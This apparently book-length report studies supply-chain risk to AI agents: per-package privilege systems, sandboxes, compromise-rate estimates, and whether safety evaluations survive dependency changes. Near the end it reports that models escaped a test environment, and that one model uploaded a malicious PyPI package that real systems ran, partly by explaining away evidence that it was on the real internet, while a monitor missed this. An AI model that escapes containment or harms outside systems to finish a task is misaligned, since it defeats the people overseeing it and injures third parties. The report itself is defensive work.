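The next line of defence assumes that malicious code has arrived and limits what it can do. Cornelissen and Balliu's *NodeShield* describes a system that attaches a list of privileges to each package in a Node.js program's SBOM and enforces the list while the program runs. There are seven groups of privileges:

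| Group | What it allows |
|---|---|
| addon | Loading compiled code |
| code | Running text as code |
| command | Starting other programs |
| crypto | Encryption and related functions |
| file-system | Reading and changing files |
| network | Network connections |
| system | Reading environment variables and other system information |

The system makes a copy of the program in which each file runs in its own restricted context. A file gets only the imports and global functions that its package's entry permits. Neither Node.js nor the original code needs changing.

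Rate-map, a small package that converts a number between 0 and 1 to a value in another range, illustrates the two checks. Version 1.0.2 depends on one package, append-type, and needs no privileges. The malicious version 1.0.3 secretly loaded dl-tar, a package it had not declared, and rewrote it with Node.js's file functions, which broke the installer for the PureScript language. The first check compares each import with the dependencies the SBOM lists for that package, so it blocks dl-tar. The second compares privileges, so it blocks the file functions, which version 1.0.2 never used.

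Attackers can get past the first check by declaring the package they want as a dependency, as they did with axios. In the tests, it was also rarely enough by itself.

NodeShield stopped 66 of 67 samples of known malware (98.51%). However, 37 of the 46 packages the samples came from were malicious from the start and had no clean version to compare with. For those, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if denying the package its privileges would have stopped it, which would have required a developer to review the requested privileges and refuse them. Another five packages attacked during installation, and the researchers had to run those packages' scripts through NodeShield by hand.

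NodeShield stopped three of four run-time attacks, each introduced by a malicious update to a different package. It did not stop the attack in node-ipc because the package's clean version already used files and the network, and the attack needed no other capabilities.

In six server projects, developers would have had to review fewer than one new privilege per update on average. Including new dependencies raised the average to between 0.67 and 12.81 privileges per dependency change. An existing project also needs a full review at the start.

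NodeShield added less than a millisecond to each request, but servers used 43% to 251% more memory. Short command-line programs took 32% to 434% longer, mostly because they started more slowly. The delay could matter for tool servers that an application starts again for each session. Three of the 86 packages and programs tested did not work with NodeShield.

The design assumes that Node.js, the package manager, the registry and the SBOM generator are trustworthy. If the SBOM omits a real dependency, NodeShield blocks a legitimate import, so the error causes a fault rather than a security hole. Several things remain outside its protection:

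- A package can misuse any privilege it already has, as node-ipc did.
- Compiled code and separately started programs can escape the restrictions, so the addon and command groups amount to full access.
- A package can misuse any data that another package passes to it.
- Packages still share some global objects, through which one can interfere with another.

### How finely to divide privileges

An earlier system for Node.js, described in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (Ohm, Pohl and Boes, 2023), took a more detailed approach, treating each built-in module and global object as a separate privilege. In a random sample of 200,000 npm packages, the median package left 78.82% of these privileges unused, or 96.56% when counted by individual function. Many of the privileges are harmless, such as handling blocks of binary data, so the percentages don't measure danger. But they show that a system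 could remove most of a typical package's access without affecting its work.

The system stopped nine of ten historical attacks, and the researchers couldn't trigger the tenth. Counting individual functions stopped no additional attacks and caused more false alarms.

Even with the coarser privileges, 14.7% of the smallest updates (those meant only for bug fixes) to 1,000 widely used packages needed new access, as did 62.5% of major updates. An automatic system would block the new access each time, possibly breaking the program. NodeShield's seven groups change less often, which is probably worth the loss of detail.

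GoLeash, by Cesarano and colleagues, determines each package's privileges by monitoring the program as it runs in a trusted environment, rather than by analyzing the package's code. Each time the program makes a system call, GoLeash traces the chain of function calls back to the package responsible and records the privilege and the chain. Once a person has approved the record, GoLeash can report anything outside it or stop the program.

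Keeping the call chain prevents a package from using another package's privileges. If a package that parses commands starts calling one that is allowed to send data, GoLeash blocks the call because that chain never occurred in the trusted runs.

The researchers had no collection of malicious Go packages, so they inserted five kinds of malicious behaviour, modelled on real attacks, into five large Go programs, one package at a time. GoLeash detected 98% of the attacks and used 1.3% to 5.1% more processor time per request. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same tasks. An agent's tasks vary much more, so a tool server might well need a legitimate function that never came up in training. GoLeash also does not cover attacks that happen while developers build a program.

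### Tracking privileges in the code agents write

NodeShield and GoLeash restrict packages, whereas *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the code that the agent itself writes. The paper's system, TACIT, is a tool server that accepts short programs in Scala 3. Before a program runs, the compiler tracks which files, commands and network connections each part of it could use, and rejects the program if it exceeds its permissions.

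TACIT can also protect secrets. It wraps a secret file's contents in a container, and the agent can process them only with functions that have no access to anything else. For example, the agent could have a trusted local model summarise a secret report, but the compiler would reject code that would send the report to a website.

The researchers tried to extract secrets in 131 trials with each of two models. Neither model leaked anything with the protection on, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restrictions did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On simulated customer service, three models did slightly better than with normal tool calls, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems instead of 43.3%.

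TACIT lets the agent's code call an outside library only if the compiler can check it or a programmer has vouched for it, so an agent could not simply install a package and use everything in it. That would be a serious restriction for a coding agent, which needs ordinary packages. TACIT trusts its own compiler and library, and presumably whatever they depend on. Its checks would not cover a compromised package that the tool server depends on. They also would not cover any external program that the agent has permission to start, which is why the researchers recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox.

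### Limits set by the operating system or network

A sandbox restricts a whole program, whatever language its packages are written in. It can hide most of the disk, prevent the program from starting other programs, or allow connections only to listed addresses. These limits also cover compiled code, and they cover install scripts if the installation runs inside the sandbox.

Permissions set for a whole program are weaker because every package in it gets the same ones. When Cesarano and colleagues merged GoLeash's per-package records into one list for each program, average detection fell from 98% to 32% across 25 combinations of a program and an attack.

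Those programs were large and needed many privileges for their normal work. A sandbox should do better for a small tool server with a narrow job. The fetch server, for instance, doesn't need to read a user's documents or contact a company's internal services. Blocking it from starting programs would stop readabilipy from using Node.js, which an operator might accept. But the server can't be limited to a short list of websites, because its purpose is to read any page the agent asks for. Malicious code in the server could therefore still send out any data it managed to read.

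Even a short list of allowed network addresses can let malware send out stolen data. The Nx malware posted stolen credentials to GitHub, which most coding agents need to reach. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is a more reliable protection, though some tools can't work without them.

Sandboxes use little computing power. The merged version of GoLeash needed 0.2% to 1.6% more processor time per request. Most of the burden is writing rules and dealing with the legitimate software they break. Ohm and colleagues cite Latch, which applies operating-system limits to npm install scripts. Its general-purpose rules blocked 1.5% of all packages. An agent that installs dozens of packages a month would run into such a block fairly regularly.

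## How often an agent inherits unreviewed or malicious code

Whether these limits are justified depends on what an agent would inherit without them. Its dependencies may include unreviewed code, that code may give the agent privileges it can use, or the agent may run malicious code. No study seems to have measured all three for agents, so the estimates below combine figures from ordinary software with assumed values, labelled "illustrative".

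### How much dependency code people review

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how much of the code in package updates someone other than its author had checked. They took the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, as of late 2021. Their program, Depdive, traces each changed line to the commit (a recorded change) on GitHub that introduced it. A commit counts as reviewed if GitHub shows a review, if a second account merged or committed it, or if an outside review tool left a record. Coverage is the share of changed lines that pass:

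| Registry | Median coverage | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| npm | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

These figures may overstate how much code was reviewed, for two reasons. About 40% of the "reviewed" commits were counted as reviewed because a second account merged or committed them, which doesn't prove that anyone read the code. Depdive also leaves out code that appears in the published package but not in the repository, and 20.1% of updates had at least one such file. Most of these files are probably harmless build products, but an attacker with a stolen publishing token could put malware there.

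The npm figure may be too low, because many npm packages contain JavaScript generated from another language, and Depdive can't trace that generated code. But the median was still only 6.1% for npm updates in which Depdive could trace all the code.

Even if a package's own maintainers review its code, the people responsible for the agent may not. Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting code in the wild*, surveyed 285 Rust developers, and only 24% said they always or often review changes before adding or updating a package. The true share may be lower, since some respondents seem to have answered about changes to their own projects. Many said reviewing everything was too much work, and 44 said they just skim the changes.

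Operators have less code to review if they trust other people's audits. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025), a tool for assessing Rust packages, draws on audits that Google, Mozilla and others publish through a system called cargo-vet.

A scan for known vulnerabilities is a poor substitute for review. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in the dependency graphs of 21.60% of about 1.08 million npm packages. The median vulnerability became public about five years and eleven months after the first affected version came out, so a package can pass a scan and still contain flaws that nobody has reported yet.

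### The chance that unreviewed code is present

If r is the share of packages with unreviewed code and n is the number of packages, then:

chance of at least one unreviewed package = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Each package has a chance of 1 − r of being fully reviewed. Multiplying this by itself n times gives the chance that all of them are, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that at least one isn't. The table uses the fetch server's seven declared packages, the average npm package's 80 dependencies and the 300 packages in OpenClaw's May release:

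| Unreviewed share (r) | 7 packages | 80 packages | 300 packages | Packages needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 0.7% | 7.7% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 1% (illustrative) | 6.8% | 55.2% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 36.5% (updates with no review) | 95.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 89% (updates not fully reviewed) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2 |

The last two rows are approximate because they apply Imtiaz and Williams' figures, which are shares of updates, to whole packages. A package with a reviewed update can still contain years of unreviewed code.

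Reviews of different packages are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the average npm package has about 80 dependencies, with only 39 maintainers between them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of maintainers review nothing and the rest review everything. The chance of at least one unreviewed package then falls from 55% to about 32%, because it depends on about 39 maintainers rather than 80 independent reviews.

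Imtiaz and Williams found similar clustering within packages. Only 11.0% of updates were fully reviewed, yet 9.0% of packages had every analysed update fully reviewed. If each update's review were independent of the last, this would be true of hardly any package with several updates. Packages from large organisations such as Google tended to have their updates reviewed consistently.

The expected number of unreviewed packages is r × n, where r is the share of packages that are unreviewed and n is the number of packages the agent has. This holds even if whether one package is reviewed is related to whether others are. For 80 packages and a share of 36.5%, the expected number is about 29. This number is more useful to an operator than the probability of having at least one unreviewed package, which is close to one for any realistic agent. If "unreviewed" means that nobody responsible for the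 agent has read the code, r is probably close to one for most deployments, and the formula is hardly needed.

### The chance that the agent can reach new privileges

Most unreviewed code gives an agent nothing new. Let q be the chance that the unreviewed code in a package provides access beyond the documented tools and that the agent can trigger it. The chance that this is true of at least one package is:

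1 − (1 − r·q)^n

With 80 packages that nobody has reviewed (r = 1), the result is 7.7% if q is 0.1% and 55% if q is 1%. Both values of q are illustrative. The results match two in the table above because the arithmetic is the same, but here they depend almost entirely on q.

There is no good general value for q. Research on reachability suggests it is small, and *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) likewise notes that many vulnerability alerts concern code the application never invokes. But privileges such as file access are much more common than known flaws.

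The value also depends on the agent. It is close to zero for packages that run under the same account as an agent's unrestricted shell. For an agent with narrow tools, it depends on which inputs the tools accept and where they run.

Data on whole tool servers give a more direct estimate. Zha and colleagues confirmed that nine of 100 randomly chosen servers had tools that could be combined in unintended ways. As an illustration, if an agent used five servers and each independently had a 9% chance of this problem, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 − 0.91^5, or about 38%. The extra access doesn't necessarily come from dependencies, and popular servers may have the problem less often. Still, 38% is a substantial risk for an agent whose description lists only ordinary tools.

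### The chance of installing a compromised version

A compromised version harms an agent only if the agent installs it while it is available, so the estimate needs three inputs for each package:

- λ is the number of times a year that attackers compromise the package, on average.
- k is the number of fresh installs a year, meaning installs that can pick up a new version.
- w is the time that a bad version stays available, in years.

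If the agent installs the package at regular intervals, it is certain to pick up any bad version that stays available for longer than one interval. If the version disappears sooner, the chance is its lifetime divided by the interval, or k·w. With weekly installs and a version that lasts one day, the chance is one in seven. The formula min(1, k·w) covers both cases.

Multiplying by λ gives the number of bad versions of that package that the agent should expect to install in a year. Adding up the results for all packages (the symbol Σ) gives the expected total. If compromises are independent and happen at a constant rate, the chance of installing none is exp(−total), a standard result for rare events. Therefore:

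chance of installing at least one = 1 − exp(−Σ λ·min(1, k·w))

When the total is small, the chance is almost equal to the total.

The Databricks study allows a rough estimate of λ. Its figures, as reported in EconoTimes, imply that about 378 npm packages (7% of 5,400) were compromised in eleven months. Churilov puts the number of registered npm names at about 4.2 million, so the rate was about 0.009% per package over the eleven months, or 0.01% a year. For a graph of 80 packages, the chance of installing a compromised version over the eleven months was about 0.7%, provided the agent installed the packages often enough to pick up every bad version.

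Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and found that they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. An agent would have to install a package about eight times a day to be sure of receiving a version that was online for that long. At that rate, the yearly chance of installing a malicious version of any of 80 packages is about 0.8%. It falls to 0.10% with daily installs and 0.014% with weekly installs.

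Santos-Grueiro also counted 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised between April 2023 and September 2026. That is about 470 a year, or 0.011% of all names, very close to the rate from Databricks' data. The agreement is partly luck, because the two counts cover different periods and the number of attacks has grown. Counts of malicious packages in general vary far more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* gives Sonatype's total for 2025 as 454,648, about 84 times Databricks' total. Sonatype covered more registries and presumably counted many packages that nobody would install, so its total is unsuitable for λ.

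### Popular packages and pinned packages

Dividing by 4.2 million names treats an abandoned experiment as equally likely to be attacked as axios, although attackers prefer packages with many users.

Between September 2025 and August 2026, attackers compromised chalk, debug, axios, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, all presumably among the 1,000 most downloaded packages on npm. If no others in that group were compromised, this crude count gives a rate of 0.6% a year, about 60 times the registry average. There were probably others, so the true rate may be higher. At 0.6%, an agent that uses 80 packages from this group and installs every compromised version would have about a 38% chance of receiving malicious code in a year, compared with 0.8% at the registry average.

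That calculation assumes packages are compromised independently, but the six packages were compromised in only three attacks. Santos-Grueiro's 1,654 packages came from 33 incidents, an average of 50 per incident. Packages that share a maintainer tend to be compromised together. This makes the chance of at least one compromise lower than the formula gives, but an affected agent may receive several bad packages at once. The rate isn't constant either, since Databricks' monthly counts varied fifteenfold.

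A lockfile lowers k because, as long as an agent keeps using the same one, only changes to that file count as fresh installs, even if the agent starts a hundred times a day. Automatic updates raise k again. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 56.2% of Dependabot update schedules were daily. However, automatic systems merged only 8.17% of the updates Dependabot proposed, so most bad versions would probably have disappeared before someone accepted them.

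Pinning offers no protection if the pinned version is already malicious. The formula also doesn't cover that case, because it counts only new compromises.

### How long malicious packages stay available

Of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases, 36 were gone within a day, and the other five lasted longer or have no known removal time. Those few long-lived releases matter a lot to an agent that installs every day. Such an agent has only about a 13% chance of installing a release that lasts the median 3.1 hours, but it is almost sure to install one that lasts more than a day. If we assume for illustration that the 36 short-lived releases each lasted 3.1 hours, the other five would account for about half of the agent's exposure, and using the median alone would understate its risk by nearly half.

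A one-day waiting period would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day period would have kept out 40. Because the long-lived releases account for so much of a daily installer's exposure, a one-day wait might cut that exposure by only about half, while a seven-day wait would remove almost all of it.

Waiting also did better than a pnpm setting that refuses a release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. The setting flagged 17 of the 41 releases, and Santos-Grueiro argues that the attackers could have avoided 15 of those flags by adding proof of origin.

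These 41 releases all came from attacks on legitimate packages, which many people use and watch. Packages that attackers create themselves can stay available much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times while it was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes a campaign that published eight npm packages starting in August 2023. For packages like these, k·w soon reaches one.

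Removal from the registry may not end the exposure either. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI. An agent that installs from a mirror that is slow to remove such packages can therefore have a much larger w than one that installs from PyPI.

Installing a malicious version does not always run its code. npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, and 78% of the compromised versions in Databricks' data had new or changed install scripts. If we assume, for illustration, that those versions had no other way to start, an agent on npm 12 would run only about a fifth of the malware it installed. Pip gives its users less protection, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4% of the malicious packages in its PyPI data acted at installation.

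### The chance of installing an invented name

When models mentioned a package in Churilov's test, they invented the name 3.63% to 5.02% of the time. Within about six months, someone had registered 1.1% of the distinct invented names. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.04% to 0.06%, so about one mention in 2,000 would be of an invented name that someone later registered.

This depends on several assumptions:

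- The 1.1% is a share of different names, while the calculation needs a share of mentions. A few names account for a large part of the mentions, so the registration of one common name could change the result considerably.
- The agent tries to install every package that it mentions, without first checking that the name is right.
- Its tasks produce as many invented names as Churilov's questions did. Ordinary work with well-known libraries may produce far fewer.
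- The test found names that didn't exist when the model wrote them. Malicious packages that were already waiting under such names aren't included.

Only one of the 25 registered packages is known to have contained malware. Counting only that package reduces the result to about 0.002%, or two mentions in 100,000. As a rough comparison, *Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious packages during three months in which 8,249 new packages appeared on PyPI. If all 219 were new, 2.7% of new packages were malicious, which is not far from one in 25 (4%).

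If an agent made 1,000 independent package mentions a year (an illustrative figure), it would have a 33% to 42% chance of installing at least one package registered under an invented name, but only about a 2% chance of installing known malware this way. The true chances are probably lower because real agents mention the same packages repeatedly, so their mentions aren't independent.

### Three deployments compared

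The first deployment is a narrow agent with only the fetch server and a lockfile that its operator renews once a month. The second is a coding agent that sets up new projects every day and chooses which packages to install. The third loads public skills and, about once a week, installs the packages they require. The package counts and install frequencies are illustrative, and the calculation uses Santos-Grueiro's median of 3.1 hours for w. It also applies the same npm rates to all three deployments, although the fetch server is a Python package.

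| | Narrow agent | Coding agent | Agent with public skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages (illustrative) | 30 | 500 | 200 |
| Fresh installs a year (illustrative) | 12 | 365 | 52 |
| Unreviewed code present | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| New privileges within reach | Depends on the tool's inputs | Few beyond its shell | Few beyond its shell |
| Yearly chance of a compromised version, at 0.01% per package | 0.001% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
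| Yearly chance of a compromised version, at 0.6% per package | 0.08% | 32% | 2.2% |

All three almost certainly contain unreviewed code, but their chances of installing a compromised version differ by a factor of several hundred. The coding agent's 32% is surely too high, because it is calculated as if all 500 of its packages were as attractive to attackers as the most popular ones. The 0.6% figure, however, is probably too low for an agent that mostly uses well-known packages.

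The table also leaves out wrong dependency choices, which mainly affect the coding agent. Google describes a reported case in which North Korean attackers uploaded malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and an AI coding agent helped write a change that added one to a legitimate trading project. Such a choice may take effect before reviewers can intervene. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) points out that when a model writes the manifest, it picks the versions before any developer or security tool has looked at them.

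For the third agent, the skills themselves may be a bigger risk than compromised packages. Jia and colleagues matched 194 of about 1.43 million skills to public reports of malicious skills. If an agent loaded, for illustration, 20 skills at random, it would have a 0.27% chance of loading at least one of the 194, about seven times the 0.04% in the table. This counts only reported skills, and some dangers are hard to spot. For example, *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour.

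Public skills are also exposed to attacks on ordinary packages. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depend on axios, or 0.24% of the collection. At that rate, a random set of 20 skills would have a 4.7% chance of including at least one. They inspected such cases by hand and found installation instructions that didn't specify a version, which could have installed the malicious version of axios during the attack.

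### Which inputs matter most

Better measurements would hardly change the estimate for unreviewed code. If r were 18% instead of 36.5%, an agent with 80 packages would still have an over 99.9% chance of inheriting some. To lower that chance, an operator would have to review nearly everything or use far fewer packages.

The chance of installing a compromised version can depend most on how often fresh installs happen. Going from monthly installs to eight a day raises it more than 200-fold when bad versions last 3.1 hours. Using the compromise rate for popular packages instead of the registry average raises it about 60-fold. The number of packages matters less because, although Arafat's averages range from about one package per project to 84, most agent software is probably in the upper part of that range or above it.

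Operators can get the number of packages from a lockfile and the frequency of installs from installation logs, and they can limit exposure to short-lived releases with a waiting period. The rate of compromise for the packages that agents actually install is harder to find, and no study seems to have published it. Registries could estimate it by weighting each attack by the number of fresh installs while the bad version was available, instead of by monthly downloads.

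The share of privileges within an agent's reach is just as uncertain, and operators can't determine it from logs. Measuring it would require sampling real tool servers, tracing which inputs reach privileged code in their dependencies, and running the servers to check the results. Without those measurements, any estimate of how often an agent gains new capabilities from its dependencies will depend mostly on an assumed value of q.

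## Which evaluation results hold when dependencies change

When an agent inherits new code, its operator has to decide whether earlier test results still apply. A result that depends on a list of tools can become wrong after a single update, while one that depends on a network block may remain valid after hundreds.

### What evaluators record

Evaluators do record some information about dependencies. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, writes a log of each evaluation. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the log's contents, which include package versions for the evaluation, the rules for approving tool calls, and the type and configuration file of the sandbox where the agent's commands run. If the test's code comes from a Git repository, the log also records the exact commit and whether the working copy had uncommitted changes.

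That is far more than a list of tools, but it isn't a full inventory. The package versions seem to cover the testing software but not everything inside the sandbox. To find out what else the sandbox contains, a reader has to follow the configuration file to a container image, which is a saved file system with software already installed.

UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that an image's name may not be enough to identify it. Inspect's default image has the tag `python:3.12-bookworm`, and the publisher can move that tag to a newer image at any time. Two tests that use a tag can therefore run different software even if their configuration files are identical. A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, always refers to the same image. If the testers used a digest and kept the image, someone could list its packages years later, and again if the first list proved incomplete.

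Developers also describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions two benchmarks from the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and explains that most tests of this kind run without internet access. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares what eight developers report about elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These details help a reader judge how hard the testers tried, but they aren't enough to reconstruct the software the tools depended on.

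The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who sign to test a model with tool access equivalent to what they expect in use. They must also keep a description of how the software components around the model fit together, as far as they know. To show that a result applies outside the test, they can document the test environment and how it differs from the real one.

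None of these measures mentions a package list, though a thorough comparison of two environments would need one. The bigger gap is that the chapter applies to the model's developer, not to a business that connects the model to a new tool server, and the developer may never hear about that change. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

### Four conclusions about one agent

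Suppose that a company runs a research assistant with two tool servers in one container. The fetch server reads web pages, and a document server returns the text of files in a project folder. The container holds a copy of that folder and no passwords. A proxy outside the container allows downloads from 20 named websites and refuses all other connections. The model itself runs elsewhere, and the agent has no shell. (The deployment and its numbers are illustrative.)

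Before deployment, the company's testers reached four conclusions:

- The agent can only read web pages and project documents, because it has no other tools.
- A monitor that reads every tool call will catch the agent if it tries to put confidential text into a web address.
- The agent can't contact the company's internal systems, because the proxy refuses the connection.
- The agent can't read scanned documents, because it failed on all 60 scans in a test. The company therefore left some scanned salary records in the folder.

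First, an update to the document server's PDF library adds a harmless package that recognises text in images, and the library starts using it. Later, a new version of the document server adds a tool for overwriting files. Finally, an attacker compromises a package that the fetch server depends on and publishes a release that searches for files and tries to send them out.

| Result rests on | Text-recognition package | New overwriting tool | Compromised release |
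|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | Same list, but "read documents" now covers scans | Wrong until someone updates the list | Still right about the agent, but doesn't cover the attacker |
| Monitoring of tool calls | Holds only if the monitor recognises confidential text from scans | Untested on the new calls | Misses the theft, which needs no tool call |
| Limits outside the container | Holds | Holds, and only the copied folder can change | Holds for blocked addresses, but not for the 20 allowed sites |
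| Measured lack of ability | Wrong | Unchanged for scans | Unchanged for the agent |

The list of tools is the weakest basis for a conclusion. Comparing the lists from before and after an update would reveal the overwriting tool but not the text recognition, because the document server still has the same tool with the same description. The salary records are now readable, but nobody has been given a reason to move them.

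Monitoring assumes that every important action appears as a tool call, which stops being true when malicious code runs by itself. It also assumes that each call still does what it did when the testers set up the monitor. A request to read `scan_014.pdf` that was harmless before a dependency update may now return someone's salary. A monitor that checks the returned text might detect this, but one that checks only the request probably can't.

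Monitoring can cover more than tool calls. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers of its less restricted models to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to end a run that leaves its permitted scope. Network monitoring could also reveal a theft like the one in the MemOS attack.

The test with scans illustrates a general weakness of failed tasks as evidence. For zero successes in 60 attempts, the usual calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.9% for the true success rate, at 95% confidence. That limit accounts only for chance and assumes that the model, tools and packages stay the same. After the update, the agent might read nearly every scan.

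Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem when they conclude that a model can't do something. Testers can reduce it by giving the agent more than it will have in use, such as extra packages, a shell or access to a package registry. If the agent still fails, adding one of those packages later is unlikely to change the result. This approach is consistent with the EU code, which requires developers to match the methods of people who might misuse the model as well as its expected tools.

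Even a generous test can't include every useful package or skill. Someone may publish a new one the following month, and good skills helped agents considerably in *SkillsBench*. Evaluators who conclude that an agent lacks an ability should therefore state which packages and skills it had when it failed.

### Why limits outside the agent can survive new code

A defender of current evaluations could reply that most of these changes don't matter if something outside the agent's process limits its network, files and credentials. The proxy in the example refuses a connection to an internal system regardless of which package makes the request, even if nobody has read that package or knows it exists. Keeping passwords out of the container also prevents a compromised package from stealing them.

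Some evaluation tools already restrict network access by default. Inspect creates a container with no network access if the person writing a test supplies no network settings. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, runs such tests on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox in Hawk can reach only the other parts of its own test and the internal system for looking up their addresses, unless someone opens the network. The keys for using the model stay outside the sandbox. At the strict setting, the person who launches a set of tests lists the permitted addresses, and an individual task can't add to them. When a task needs a password for a website, Hawk's proxy can add the password to the request so that the sandbox never receives it.

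UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into limits on tools, on access to the host machine and on the network. The reply is valid for the host and network limits, but the limits on tools may be only a list of permitted tools, with the weaknesses described above. The toolkit's users have included METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, so its design affects a fair number of published results.

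This seems to be the best available answer to the problem of inherited code, though it works only under certain conditions. It covers packages that nobody has reviewed and ones that don't exist yet. It also fits the earlier finding that an agent with an unrestricted shell gains little from another library in the same environment.

For an evaluation result to hold, the limits in deployment have to match the limits in the test, and the two can easily diverge. Inspect blocks network access by default, but a tester who supplies a custom configuration, perhaps just to add memory, replaces the whole default configuration, including the block. Docker, the software that runs the containers, then allows outgoing connections unless the new file forbids them. METR likewise warns that Hawk's standard guarantees apply to only one type of sandbox. A test on one type is poor evidence about a deployment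 on another.

A sandbox's limits apply only to code that runs inside the sandbox. In Inspect, a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it sends to the sandbox runs inside it. Code in a custom tool may therefore reach the internet even when the sandbox can't. Hawk's trusted process, which runs the tests, has open outgoing access, partly so that it can install packages. If an attacker compromised one of those packages, the sandbox's network rules would not contain it. Those rules also don't cover a remote tool server, which runs on someone else's machine.

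Permitted connections remain a risk. METR notes that some of Hawk's network settings can't stop a sandbox from sending data to an allowed site, for example by uploading it to a package registry. Hawk's own proxy is stricter and normally permits only requests that fetch something, but even those carry a little data out. We can therefore conclude that the research assistant's inherited code can't contact addresses that aren't permitted, but not that it can't send documents out.

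The software that enforces the limits also has dependencies and flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the third-party software that supplied it with packages. In autumn 2026, UK AISI fixed a flaw in Inspect that could show the approval step different values from those the tool would use.

Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs, but it leaves security updates for Docker, the container runtime and the operating system to the user. Updating this software fixes known flaws but changes the system that passed the test. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the image the agent works in, keep updating the software around it, and repeat the containment evaluation after each update.

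### When the test environment differs from its description

A restriction on an agent works only if it is actually in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and was downloaded and run by 15 real systems.

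This case is evidence of a failed assumption about the environment, not of inheritance through a dependency, because the models didn't get their internet access from a package. It matters here because it shows that a description of a test can be wrong even when the people who wrote it believe it. The earliest known incident dates from January, but neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection until a review in July.

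Finding every affected run afterwards was also difficult. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed the one from January. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four, but no others as serious. Smaller organisations may not have kept such records or may lack the means to search them.

Both the misconfiguration and the models' behavior contributed to the incidents. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment puts more blame on the models, which tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to finish their tasks. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

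A wrong description can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts, those that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

If a model solves a task using internet access that the testers didn't know about, its score doesn't measure its ability without the internet and might overstate that ability. The claim that the environment contained the model would also be false.

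Checking the connection directly takes little effort. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on its environment's configuration as its single layer of defence, and it now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. Its review of internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Hawk doesn't yet check this automatically, so METR tells users to inspect the final network settings before a sensitive run. An operator could also try to reach a harmless address that the proxy should block, both before the first run and after every update.

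### When to test again

Developers have tended to run new tests when the model changes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy at the time required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further training. Neither condition would be met if only the packages beneath the model's tools changed.

The EU code has broader conditions. Developers must update their risk report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough. Examples include access to additional tools, changes in how other systems use the model, and near misses. A new package that an existing tool depends on isn't among them, but it could qualify if it considerably widened what the model could do. If developers change the model deliberately, they must complete the new assessment before putting the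 changed version on the market.

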